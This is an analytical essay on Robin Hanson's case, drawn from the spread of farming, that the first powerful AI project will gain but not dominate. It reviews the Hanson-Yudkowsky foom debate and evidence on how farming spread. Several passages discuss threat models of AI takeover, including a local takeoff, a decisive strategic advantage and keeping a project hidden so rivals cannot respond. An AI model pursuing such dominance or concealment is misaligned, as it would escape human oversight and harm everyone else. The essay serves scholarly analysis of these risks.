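# Robin Hanson's argument from the spread of farming against a single AI winner

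## The dispute over whether one AI could take over the world

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that the first group to build very powerful artificial intelligence will probably benefit greatly but probably won't take over the world. He compares this group to the first farmers, who had a large advantage over the foragers around them but did not take over the world, because others copied them, traded with them and married them. Hanson developed the argument in 2008 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky saw a serious possibility that one AI project would outgrow the rest of humanity combined before anyone could respond.

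Both outcomes start with a project that builds a system good at improving AI, including itself. If rivals can copy the improvements, buy them or hire away the people who made them, the gains spread through the economy, and the first project ends up as one rich actor among many. If the project can keep its improvements to itself, and each one speeds up the next, it may get far ahead of everyone else. Nearly everything would then depend on the goals its builders gave the dominant AI, whereas trade, law and rivalry may still place some limits on thousands of competing AIs.

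Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and includes a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. In a summary of the book, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) reported that Hanson considered Yudkowsky's scenario quite unlikely, while Yudkowsky considered it reasonably likely so long as civilisation did not collapse first.

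Hanson opened the November exchange with a made-up company, UberTool Corp, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in private, selling only a few minor patents, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.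 Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in feedback, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement.

The dispute is over a local takeoff, or "foom", in which one AI project grows within days or weeks from minor to more powerful than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for this scenario. A small team has some deep new insights, combines them with other researchers' published work, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Writers on AI risk use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. A local takeoff would presumably confer one, but a government or a giant company might also build up such a lead over years, in public view, so arguments against a local takeoff don't rule out a decisive strategic advantage.

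Hanson put numbers on the disagreement in a post of 18 November 2008, which he and Yudkowsky later reprinted. He gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would change "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%, and Yudkowsky did not dispute this in the reply printed below the post. That figure is a loose bound, since it is consistent with an estimate of either 15% or 80%.

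Both figures cover a narrow event. "Hand-coded" means that programmers write the AI directly. Hanson thought another route, brain emulation, would probably succeed first. Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. He guessed that emulation would take two to six decades. His 1% excludes any takeover by emulations and any rise to dominance that people could see coming. Even so, he told the audience in 2011 that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should be working on the possibility.

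Hanson thinks AI might enormously speed up the whole world economy. "The issue is, how local will it be?" he said in 2011.

### Hanson's history of growth modes

Hanson approached the question of whether one AI could take over the world by using the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar past cases instead of from the details of the present one. He took the term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post of 20 June 2008, Hanson complained that almost everyone writing about the subject imagined in detail how events might unfold and forgot how quickly errors accumulate in that kind of reasoning.

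An outside view needs a set of past cases, and Hanson used the rare occasions when the world economy began to grow much faster, which he calls "singularities". He calls the eras between them growth modes, in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. He set out the figures for a general audience in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). His earlier paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) provided the statistical basis by fitting a series of exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years.

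| Growth mode | Doubling time, 2008 article | Doubling time, earlier paper | Growth per year implied by the 2008 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | 224,000–230,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | about 900 years | 860–909 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | about 15 years | 6.3 or 15 years, depending on the model | 4.7% |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | a week to a month | 1.3–2.3 weeks in the model Hanson preferred | |

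Hanson calculated the foraging figure from a population of about 10,000 proto-humans two million years ago and about 4 million people on the eve of farming. This 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, or about one every 230,000 years if they are spread evenly. He used population as a measure of the economy because most people lived close to subsistence, so more output meant more people.

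Hanson estimated the speed of the next growth mode from the size of past jumps. Farming grew some 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. If the next jump falls in the same range, he wrote, the economy would soon double every week to a month. His arithmetic is a little loose, since dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks. The faster end of his range fits the earlier paper better, because in Hanson's preferred model there, the world was still halfway through the industrial transition, with an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years.

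Hanson held the forecast fairly lightly. The published article opens with his expectation of a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, he called that a bit too bold and quoted his last draft, which had said only that such a break "may" come. Yudkowsky objected that curves of this kind stop being a guide once their underlying causes change, and asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series failed to continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

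Each of these jumps had first movers, the group that first had the innovation behind the new growth mode. In *History of Transition Inequality*, posted the day before the outside-view piece, Hanson judged that first movers had gained less with each transition, partly because ways of sharing information had improved.

### How rough the early figures are

Hanson's population figures for the deep past are weak evidence. For the period before 10,000 BC he had only two estimates, ten thousand people at about two million BC and half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BC because his source gave only a range of half a million years. He used these to replace figures he described as forty-year-old speculations from a single source. In the 2008 article he warned readers that the picture gets more speculative the further back one looks.

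The evidence for the farming era is also weaker than it looks. Hanson's population figures for it came from the same source that the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the basis of Kremer's numbers between 10,000 BC and 400 BC and concluded that they derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel was testing the rival view that growth speeds up smoothly as the world economy gets bigger. He found very little support for it, and thought a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. This mildly favors Hanson, who also believes that growth changes abruptly. But one reader replied under the review that three exponentials need more adjustable parameters than a smooth curve does, and still fit the centuries after 1500 badly.

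Archaeologists also question whether foraging populations ever grew at a steady rate. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) compared two kinds of evidence. Radiocarbon dates, whose number in each period is a proxy for population, mostly give growth of a few hundredths of a percent a year when averaged over millennia. Censuses and tax records of more recent foragers mostly give 1–3%. At those higher rates, a hundred foragers would have become billions in under 2,000 years, so real populations must have boomed and crashed repeatedly. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated such populations and found that the resulting radiocarbon records would preserve the long-run average growth rate but not the booms and crashes. They add that the prehistoric stretches of global population curves are "usually assumed rather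 than inferred from data". They also argue that forager numbers could grow in the long run only as far as the environment became more productive, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a foraging economy that grew through its own innovations.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, estimated that populations worldwide grew by about 0.04% a year through most of the last 12,000 years, and that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers of the same period. This is the most troublesome finding for Hanson's scheme because it threatens the claim that farming caused growth to speed up. His very slow average for the deep past survives, because a rate of 0.04% doubles a population about every 1,700 years and cannot have held through the previous two million years, which would have had room for more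 than a thousand doublings.

Other radiocarbon studies give mixed results. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* reports that growth in Europe and the Near East continued the forager trend, except for a bulge of about 500 years while farming was crossing Europe. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) reports that population in the central Mediterranean rose markedly when farming arrived around 8,100 years ago and peaked some six centuries later.

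So growth over the last ten thousand years was much faster than the average before it, but nobody can say with confidence by how much, which makes any forecast of doubling times in weeks uncertain too. That uncertainty matters less to the dispute over takeover, which depends on who got the gains at each transition, and the evidence on that is mostly of a different kind.

### The 2011 debate

On 29 June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky held a private debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was, roughly, that AI's first movers would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers of farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The motion's wording differs between the two accounts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted. In the transcript Hanson recalls it as a "larger" share, but in his own report four days later he wrote "much larger", a harder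 claim for Yudkowsky to defend.

Farming was thus the agreed standard of comparison, and a harder one to beat than industry. Hanson reckoned that the first movers in industry had gained even less than the first farmers, so an AI project that gained more than the first farmers did would also surpass the first movers in industry.

The motion is also easier to satisfy than the story about the basement. If a handful of AI companies came to control three-quarters of the world economy over ten years, the motion would arguably be true even without a local takeoff. The wording also doesn't specify whether a share of the world is measured in descendants, wealth or power, and the first farmers' share could be quite different on each measure.

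Before the speeches, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson. Hanson won by losing fewer supporters, seven to Yudkowsky's thirteen, but the larger change was that 20 fewer people took a side. When the moderator remarked on how many people were now undecided, Hanson replied, "Good. You should be undecided." The moderator called the tally "highly unscientific", and Hanson wrote that his win probably revealed little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

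## Hanson's argument from farming

Hanson had worked out the reasoning behind the Jane Street motion three years earlier. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he suggested three reasons why first movers' gains had shrunk and applied the trend to AI. He expected "only a moderate amount of inequality" from the next transition, and did not expect anything like an AI in a basement taking over the world.

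He added to the argument in 2011 and 2016. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. On a few occasions, an innovation has made the world economy, or whatever came before it, grow many times faster.
2. First movers gained on everyone else each time, but by less at each transition. Early humans displaced their nearest rivals almost completely. The first farmers and their descendants accounted for about half of farming's spread. The first movers in industry gained less still.
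3. These gains shrank for reasons that mostly still apply, chiefly that people share information more easily and depend on one another more.
4. Powerful AI would bring another transition of the same kind.
5. So the first group to build powerful AI will probably gain from it, but not enough to dominate everyone else.

The conclusion is only probable, because the argument extends a pattern from a few past cases to a new one. Yudkowsky rejected premise 4 from the start. Commenting on Hanson's posts in November 2008, he wrote that farming "sets too low a standard" and that neither of the two successful world takeovers in history was farming or industry. He meant the first self-replicating molecules and the human brain.

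### Why first movers might gain less each time

One of Hanson's three causes is the number of human generations in which first movers can outbreed their neighbours. He supposed that first movers might keep their advantage for some fixed fraction of the economy's doubling time before others find similar innovations. If so, they have fewer generations when the economy doubles faster. Assuming 25-year generations, one doubling took about 10,000 generations among foragers and 36 among farmers, and it takes 0.6 of a generation in the industrial economy.

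Suppose the lead lasts a tenth of a doubling time, and first movers raise 1% more surviving children per generation than their neighbours. Among foragers, the lead would last 1,000 generations, and first movers would multiply about 21,000-fold relative to their neighbours. Among farmers, it would last 3.6 generations, and the gain would be less than 4%. In the industrial economy, the gain would be about 0.06%.

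Hanson admitted that this cause is sensitive to changes in generation times, and AI could change them drastically. If a machine mind took a day to copy, a doubling time of a week to a month would contain 7 to 30 generations, and the upper end is close to farming's 36. If copying took an hour, there would be hundreds of generations. The supply of hardware would limit how many copies could run, but this cause may well favor the first mover in AI, so the argument is probably stronger without it.

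Easier sharing of information is a stronger reason. When two lineages can't learn from each other, a useful new trait spreads only if those who have it displace those who don't. Chimpanzees couldn't pick up human language by listening to it, but a forager could watch a neighbour sow, get some seed and plant it the next year.

Hanson developed this point in *Friendliness Factors*, a post from 16 November 2008 that he and Yudkowsky reprinted. He imagined several firms competing to make the next generation of a product such as a lawnmower, and listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best firm pulls ahead. Information leaks narrow the gap because rivals copy the best design. Shared standards make leaks more useful because firms that build things in similar ways can better understand what they learn about each other.

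He then applied the list to history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, an extremely unequal outcome. Farming and industry produced much smaller differences between competitors, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily between them, partly because of shared standards. He didn't say what standards farmers and foragers shared, but they had the same kind of bodies and could learn each other's languages.

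Other factors on his list would have helped the first farmers. If a resource is worth much more than the effort of seizing and defending it, whoever takes it first can use it to get further ahead, and good farmland may have been such a resource. Since Hanson gave the factors no weights, the list is more useful for explaining how farming turned out than for predicting a new case. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor Hanson listed and added several more, so they differed over which ones would matter most for AI.

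The remaining cause is interdependence. A group can more easily displace rivals it doesn't need, and when firms buy inputs from one another, the winner's suppliers gain too. Hanson's example was Britain, which started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. He thought Western Europe industrialised as a unit and gained more relative to outsiders.

Interdependence is harder to apply to farming, because early farming villages presumably grew most of what they ate and Hanson named nothing they needed from foragers. Interdependence also offers little protection to people outside the trading unit. In the 2011 debate, Hanson said Edinburgh had gained some advantage from being early without taking over the world, but he conceded that northern Europe had come closer to that.

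### Copying, marrying and trading

In his five-minute opening speech at Jane Street, Hanson said the farming revolution was "more like a fifty–fifty split" between the initial farmers "spreading out and taking over territory" and other locals copying them and interbreeding with them. The remark was an aside, and he cited no source. Researchers can now use ancient DNA to check the figure region by region.

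The split is less clear than it sounds because Hanson grouped interbreeding with copying, even though a child of a farmer and a forager has both ancestries. A region where farmers arrived and married locals for centuries could therefore count towards either half. Half is also a large share, and few people would be reassured if one AI company and its offshoots ended up with half the world.

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), his report on the event, Hanson emphasized the latecomers more. Second movers in farming and industry "still made big gains", he wrote, while chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor complement them well enough to benefit from human culture. He also argued that neither farming nor industry immediately let the world support more people, but that each made this capacity grow faster. He thought the key to each was a better way of spreading innovations. If so, a group that hoarded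 its innovations would cut itself off from what makes a new growth mode fast. His claim that farming did not immediately let the world support more people is doubtful, though, since a planted field can feed more people than the same land does wild, from the first good harvest.

Hanson restated the argument to Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was investigating the risks of advanced AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he said that early humans gained a decisive advantage over other species because those species could neither copy them nor trade with them. The innovators in farming and industry gained an advantage that was "significant but not decisive", because others could copy the innovation fairly quickly or complement it, which means supplying something the innovator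 needs and so sharing in the gains through trade.

He expected this to continue, both among groups developing AI and between humans and AIs. A local takeoff would therefore require an AI that didn't need to trade or cooperate with anyone in any domain, which he thought unlikely.

That condition looks too strong. Hanson also told Open Philanthropy that Europeans were generally better than their contemporaries at producing innovations, but that their need to trade with the rest of the world kept them from gaining a decisive advantage. Yet European states ruled much of the world while trading with it. Someone who needs trading partners has a reason to keep them alive and productive, but may still be able to rule them.

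In 2016, Hanson's main reason for doubting a local takeoff was his view that the brain is made up of many different modules, so improving any one of them does little for the whole. The spread of farming is supporting evidence for the same conclusion.

### Why slowness is not the point

Farming took thousands of years to spread, while powerful AI might spread in months. This difference alone doesn't show that latecomers to AI would have less chance to respond than latecomers to farming did, because copying may speed up along with growth.

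Suppose a group that produces a thousandth of the world's output moves to a new growth mode while everyone else's output stays constant. After ten doublings, the group's output is 1,024 times larger and slightly exceeds that of the rest of the world combined. Those doublings would take 9,000 years at farming's average rate, but between ten weeks and ten months at the rate Hanson projected for the next growth mode.

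The assumption that everyone else's output does not grow has little effect on the result. Foragers doubling every 250,000 years would have grown by about 2.5% in those 9,000 years, and today's economy, doubling every 15 years, would grow by about 4% in ten months. The assumption that nobody copies the group matters far more. If the group has the new growth mode to itself for a while, and everyone else then adopts it and grows equally fast, the group's share of world output stays constant from then on.

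| Exclusive lead | Time at farming's average rate | Time at Hanson's projected rate | Group's final share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 900 years | 1 week to 1 month | 0.2% |
| 3 doublings | 2,700 years | 3 weeks to 3 months | 0.8% |
| 7 doublings | 6,300 years | 7 weeks to 7 months | 11% |
| 10 doublings | 9,000 years | 10 weeks to 10 months | 51% |
| 13 doublings | 11,700 years | 13 weeks to 13 months | 89% |

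A lead of three doublings leaves the group with less than 1% of world output, whether the lead lasts 2,700 years or three weeks. So the exclusive lead has to be measured in doublings. If copying speeds up as much as growth does, a fast transition is no more likely than a slow one to produce a single winner.

A project that starts much smaller needs relatively few extra doublings to catch up. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson put world output in 2008 at about $50 trillion a year. A project spending $50 million a year, a millionth of that, would have needed 20 doublings to match the rest of the world, while one spending $50 billion would have needed ten.

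The same arithmetic creates a problem for farming as a test case. By Hanson's count, the economy doubled only seven times in the farming era. A thousandth of the 4 million or so people alive at its start is 4,000. Growing at the average rate, they would have ended the era with about 11% of the world even if nobody had copied them. Either the first farmers grew much faster than the later average, or slow growth alone would have kept them from taking over. In the second case, the lack of a takeover is little evidence of the power of copying.

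For AI, Hanson's conclusion depends on the exclusive lead lasting only a few doublings, so the time needed to copy must shrink roughly as fast as the doubling time. In 2008 he offered this only as a supposition, that the lead might be a fixed ratio of a doubling time. If rivals instead needed a full year to catch up, the lead would last 12 doublings at the slower end of his projection and 52 at the faster end. Twelve doublings would give the group in the example about 80% of world output.

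Rivals might get some warning of the next transition. Hanson calculated that if it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, about three years would pass between the first noticeable departure from normal growth and the economy doubling annually. That would give rivals a long time to copy an innovation, provided they could see it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed visibility in a December 2008 exchange that they later reprinted. Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and people could see the AI after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". Even at the slower of Hanson's projected rates, one doubling a month, there would be 24 doublings in two years.

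### One winner or a winning class

Hanson accepts that farmers displaced hunters. In a post of 15 November 2008 he listed this alongside humans displacing chimpanzees and industry displacing farming. In IEEE Spectrum he wrote that the communities founded by a few early farmers grew so fast that they soon accounted for most of the world's population. A great many separate groups practised farming, and he denies only that one of them ended up ruling the others.

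The argument therefore doesn't show that people who fail to adopt AI will be safe. Foragers who kept to the old way of life lost most of their land to farmers, though no single farming people conquered the world. It also doesn't guarantee that humans as a whole will keep their place among AIs. Hanson thought machines might eventually push wages so low that most humans couldn't live on their labor alone, although he expected a small part of the new wealth to support them comfortably. He based his hopes for peace on the same kinds of ties he credits with limiting the first farmers. Short and tall people trade with, befriend and marry one another, which makes a war between them almost unthinkable, and he thought robots well integrated into the economy would be similarly unlikely to exterminate humans.

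In an undated blog post, *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson wrote that the inequality caused by transitions seems to have fallen over time, but that the next transition will probably still bring large inequalities between places. He thought a place's gains would depend less on whether the technology originated there than on whether it had the necessary inputs, strong demand and, perhaps most importantly, laws it could change quickly. The biggest winners might therefore not be the inventors.

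Hanson's three causes leave out another reason the first farmers didn't become a single power, which is that they multiplied by splitting up. Children left to found new villages, whose people in time became strangers or enemies to those in the old ones. Yudkowsky mentioned a factor of this kind in his comments on *Friendliness Factors*, where he said that competitors who divide and differentiate as they reproduce are more likely to produce a family of separate lineages. This may explain much of the farming case even where nobody copied anything. It would apply to AI only if the copies of a successful AI also diverged.

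### How few cases there are

The claim that first movers gain less with each transition rests on three cases. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson counted "perhaps four" transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. At Jane Street, he compared first movers in only the last three. Even if their gains were random, three cases would fall in descending order one time in six.

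The three also differ in who the rivals were. Early humans competed with other species, which could hardly copy them, while the first farmers and industrialists competed with other people. The large drop from humans to farming fits Hanson's point about sharing information. But an AI company's rivals are also people, so the closest precedents are farming and industry, which leaves only two points for the trend.

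Even the order of those two depends on who counts as the first mover in industry. If it was Britain or Edinburgh, the gains were modest and the downward trend continues. If it was Western Europe, the gains were arguably larger than those of any group of early farmers, and the trend reverses. Hanson has a reason to prefer the smaller unit, since the dispute is about a single AI project. But then the comparison in farming should also be with a single village or valley, and nobody knows which one farmed first or what happened to its people.

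## How farming spread

Hanson suggested that farming spread half through farmers moving into new areas and half through locals joining them. Since then, geneticists have recovered DNA from thousands of ancient skeletons, and archaeologists have dated many more early farming sites. The results support his conclusion that no group of farmers took over, but in Europe, where the evidence is best, far fewer foragers copied or married the farmers than he supposed.

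### Many first farmers

People domesticated crops independently in at least seven regions, according to *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication*: eastern North America, Mesoamerica, the Andes, sub-Saharan Africa, China, the Fertile Crescent and Near Oceania (the area around New Guinea). Dividing these regions more finely raises the count. *Tendencies in the Tempo of Prehistoric Agricultural Expansions*, a 2025 review by Joaquim Fort, mentions five possible origins for millet farming in northern China alone and three for rice in the Yangtze basin.

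Some of the regions that started farming later were not far behind. According to Fort, domesticated emmer, a kind of wheat, appeared in the Zagros Mountains of western Iran about 9,800 years ago. People in Mexico first domesticated maize about 9,000 years ago. In northern China, two kinds of millet had begun to adapt to cultivation by 6,500 years ago, according to *Unravelling domestication*. At Hanson's 900-year doubling time for the farming economy, Mexico was about one doubling behind the Zagros, and northern China was fewer than four behind.

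People in Mexico developed farming without copying it from the Zagros. Farming later spread across Europe at about a kilometre a year. At that speed, farmers from the Near East would have needed more than 5,000 years to reach northern China, and people there were growing their own crops long before those farmers could have arrived. So independent invention also limited the first farmers' gains, but only because they spread slowly over a large world.

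In and around the Fertile Crescent, the evidence fits Hanson's account better. LaPolice, Williams and Huber note in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating and limited cultural transmission* (2025) that the Fertile Crescent had several centres of early farming with genetically distinct populations. People in the Zagros tended wild barley, wheat, lentils and peas for more than 2,000 years before domesticated forms appeared. Fort cites two ancient-DNA studies from 2016, by Broushaki and colleagues and by Lazaridis and colleagues, which trace the farming that spread into South Asia to the Zagros. Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez and colleagues reported in *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers* (2019) that a genome from central Anatolia, dating from before farming, suggests that the first farmers there descended from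 local foragers.

Neighbouring peoples in the Near East probably either learned farming from one another or developed it in parallel. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart from DNA, because local ancestry persists in both cases. Either would have kept any one people from monopolizing farming.

### The wave of advance

Europe is a cleaner test because nobody there farmed until Near Eastern crops and animals arrived. Archaeologists long disagreed about whether farmers multiplied and moved in (demic diffusion) or foragers took up farming from others (cultural diffusion).

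In 1971 Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza plotted the radiocarbon dates of 53 early farming sites against their distance from the Near East and found that farming had advanced at about 1 km a year. They then asked whether multiplying farmers could have produced this speed unaided. Their "wave of advance" model, borrowed from population biology, has two ingredients. Farmers at the frontier have plenty of land, so their numbers grow at some rate *a* per year. Their children also settle some distance away, in no particular direction, and *D* measures how quickly this scatters people across the map. The frontier then moves at

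v = 2√(aD)

The formula for the wave's speed comes from its leading edge, where there are few farmers. Their density there changes through growth, at rate a, and through movement from more crowded places nearby, at a rate set by D. Suppose density falls off ahead of the frontier as e^(−λ(x − vt)), where x is distance, t is time, v is the wave's speed and a larger λ means a sharper edge. Putting this into the equation for growth and movement gives λv = a + Dλ², so v = a/λ + Dλ. The smallest possible v is 2√(aD), which occurs when λ = √(a/D). A population that starts in a limited area eventually spreads at this minimum speed, which doesn't depend on how many people the land can eventually feed.

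In *Time-Delayed Theory of the Neolithic Transition in Europe* (1999), Fort and Méndez corrected the model for the years children spend with their parents before moving away. This delay divides the speed by 1 + aT/2, where a is the annual growth rate and T is the length of a generation in years. They took their growth rate of 3.2% a year from two populations that had settled empty land. They took the average squared distance moved per generation, 1,544 km², from Ethiopian shifting farmers and Aboriginal Australians. Dividing that distance figure by 4T, with T at 25 years, gives a D of 15.4 km² a year.

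With these inputs, 2√(0.032 × 15.4) is 1.4 km a year. Dividing by the correction for delay, which is also 1.4, lowers the speed to 1.0 km a year. Fort and Méndez also pointed out that earlier calculations had omitted the 4 in 4T, and that omitting it doubles the predicted speed.

The prediction fits the measured speed well. In *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (2005), Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman used dates from 735 sites to measure a speed of 0.6–1.3 km a year. The corrected model gave 0.6–1.1 km a year for a plausible range of inputs. Farming took more than 3,000 years, or about a hundred generations, to reach north-west Europe. However, none of the model's inputs comes from data on prehistoric farmers, so modellers have to assume that those farmers bred and moved roughly as people in recent non-industrial societies do.

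If they did, their numbers at the frontier doubled about every 22 years, some forty times as fast as Hanson's average for the farming era. Slow growth is then less likely to be the only reason farmers failed to take over. At that pace the pioneers could have multiplied a thousandfold in 220 years, but only where there was still land to fill, and each generation had to look farther away for it than the last.

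### People or ideas

Multiplying farmers alone would have spread at about the right speed, but the fit is too loose to rule out a contribution from foragers. In *Synthesis between demic and cultural diffusion in the Neolithic transition in Europe*, Fort (2012) combined both processes in one model and concluded that cultural diffusion explains about 40% of the speed. On that estimate, a frontier that moved at 1 km a year would have moved at 0.6 km a year if no foragers had joined the farmers.

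Foragers who join the farmers speed up the frontier because they add to the number of farmers who will have children and move on. Fort's 2025 review gives the speed as 2√((a + η/T)D), where η is the number of foragers who join per farmer per generation. With Fort and Méndez's inputs, η must be about 1.4 for these foragers to account for 40% of the speed, so each pioneer would have had to bring in more than one forager.

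LaPolice and colleagues, biologists at Pennsylvania State University, simulated individual farmers and foragers on a map of Europe, each with a chromosome, a position and a way of life. Each year the simulated people moved, mated, aged and sometimes died, and foragers with many farmers around them were more likely to convert to farming. The team then looked for the conversion rate that best reproduced the ancestry found in the DNA of 618 people who lived between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. Among these people, the share of ancestry from early farmers falls by about 7.5 percentage points for every 1,000 km from where the spread began.

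In the best fit, about one farmer in a thousand at the frontier converted a forager each year. At that rate, cultural diffusion accounts for 0.5% of the speed at which farming spread. If the mixing came from marriage instead of conversion, fewer than 3% of matings were between farmers and foragers.

The gap between 40% and 0.5% comes mostly from the evidence each study used. Fort's 2012 estimate relied on how fast farming spread. That speed barely changes when a few foragers join the farmers, but ancestry changes a great deal. The speeds in this table come from Fort's formula with the inputs above, and the ancestry results come from simulations by LaPolice and colleagues.

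| Foragers joining, per farmer per generation | Share of the speed due to joining | Effect on ancestry in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.5% | matches the ancient DNA |
| 0.075 | 4% | above this rate, farmer ancestry falls below half across most of the map |
| 1.4 | 40% | farmer ancestry does not spread across Europe |

The children of foragers who took up farming were farmers too, and some of them became the next pioneers. Over a hundred generations, a small inflow of foragers could therefore change the ancestry of a whole continent while adding almost nothing to the speed at which farming spread. An inflow large enough to explain 40% of that speed would have left Europe's farmers with mostly forager ancestry, and ancient DNA rules that out.

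Fort's own later work produced a similar result to the other research group's, using a different part of the genome. In *The ancient cline of haplogroup K* (2017), Isern, Fort and de Rioja examined mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, in 513 early farmers. They tracked one family of lineages that Europe's foragers almost entirely lacked. These lineages become rarer with distance from Syria, and the rate of decline implies that only about 2% of farmers had children with foragers or taught them to farm.

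The estimate by LaPolice and colleagues is less precise than its margins of error suggest. These are around 1–2% for a single map, but changing the map, the death rates or the period the skeletons come from gives results ranging from about 0.0007 to 0.0013 a year. The main model also doesn't allow for farmers going back to foraging. Neither problem is nearly large enough to restore the 40% figure.

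A low rate of conversion still doesn't mean that farmers killed or drove out most foragers. LaPolice and colleagues start from an estimate that farming supported about twenty times as many people as foraging did on the same land. Suppose farmers fill a valley around a band of foragers, who all survive and join them once it is full. If everyone then has equally large families, the foragers supply one part in twenty-one of the later ancestry, or about 5%. If they had joined when the first farmers arrived, they would have multiplied along with them and supplied a much larger share. "Population replacement", in which newcomers supply most of a region's later ancestry, can therefore result from foragers joining late as well as from violence.

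The DNA also doesn't show how willingly foragers joined. LaPolice and colleagues note that their conversion rate would include foragers whom farmers forced to change their way of life.

### Where foragers held on

The share of forager ancestry varied widely within Germany. Isern and colleagues quote an estimate that early farmers there had 93% Anatolian and 7% forager ancestry. LaPolice and colleagues report that some people buried much later at Blätterhöhle, also in Germany, had up to 85% forager ancestry. The figure is about 63% at Tangermünde and 50–63% at Mont-Aimé in north-eastern France. Some forager groups had evidently survived near farmers for a very long time before mixing with them.

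Foragers and farmers who lived side by side often intermarried little. In the Iron Gates, a stretch of the Danube valley, they were neighbours for centuries and hardly mixed. Studies of Atlantic France and Scandinavia found no farmer ancestry in foragers who lived at the same time as farmers nearby. This is a problem for Hanson's argument, because he counted interbreeding among the main ways locals shared in the gains.

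Within Europe, copying is most likely to have mattered in the north, though the evidence conflicts. In *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition across different regions of Europe*, Fort (2015) mapped the speed of farming's spread from about 900 sites. He concluded that the spread was cultural in the north, in the Alps and west of the Black Sea, where it was slow, and that the movement of farmers played a part in the Balkans and central Europe. He attributed slow spread to copying because recent foragers have learned farming only from farmers living close by. In *Neolithic Transitions*, Fort (2023) predicts a speed of at most 0.66 km a year if farming spread only by copying, and at least 0.68 km a year if farmers moved.

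Farming could also have spread slowly because the farmers' population grew slowly. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* (2018), by Fort, Pareta and Sørensen, found that farming crossed Scandinavia at 0.44–0.66 km a year, which is within the range for pure copying. But the paper also used archaeological dates to estimate how fast the region's first farmers multiplied, and the rate was low enough that farming could have spread at that speed mainly through the movement of farmers. LaPolice and colleagues found slightly less conversion north of 45 degrees latitude than south of it, which also counts against Fort's map. There is better evidence for copying farther east, where ancient DNA from Latvia and Ukraine points to a larger role for cultural diffusion, according to Fort's 2023 chapter.

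### Beyond Europe

The spread of farming within south-west Asia left local ancestry largely in place. Researchers have usually taken this as a sign of copying, but simulations by LaPolice and colleagues show that it might not be. If between 5 and 100 farmers in a thousand convert a forager each year, the farmers' own expansion still accounts for most of the frontier's advance, but their ancestry hardly spreads because converts' descendants soon outnumber those of the original farmers among the pioneers. This supports Hanson's argument almost as well as copying would, since the locals' descendants still end up as farmers.

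In Africa, Bantu-speaking farmers began spreading from the Nigeria–Cameroon border area about 5,000 years ago and brought farming to much of the continent south of the equator, where people had lived by foraging. According to Fort's 2025 review, they spread through the east of the continent at 0.5–1.5 km a year eastwards and 1.3–2.5 km a year southwards. The faster southward spread may mean that more foragers joined the farmers there, but the estimates are based on only 31 early sites. The European case also shows that speed is weak evidence of how many foragers joined.

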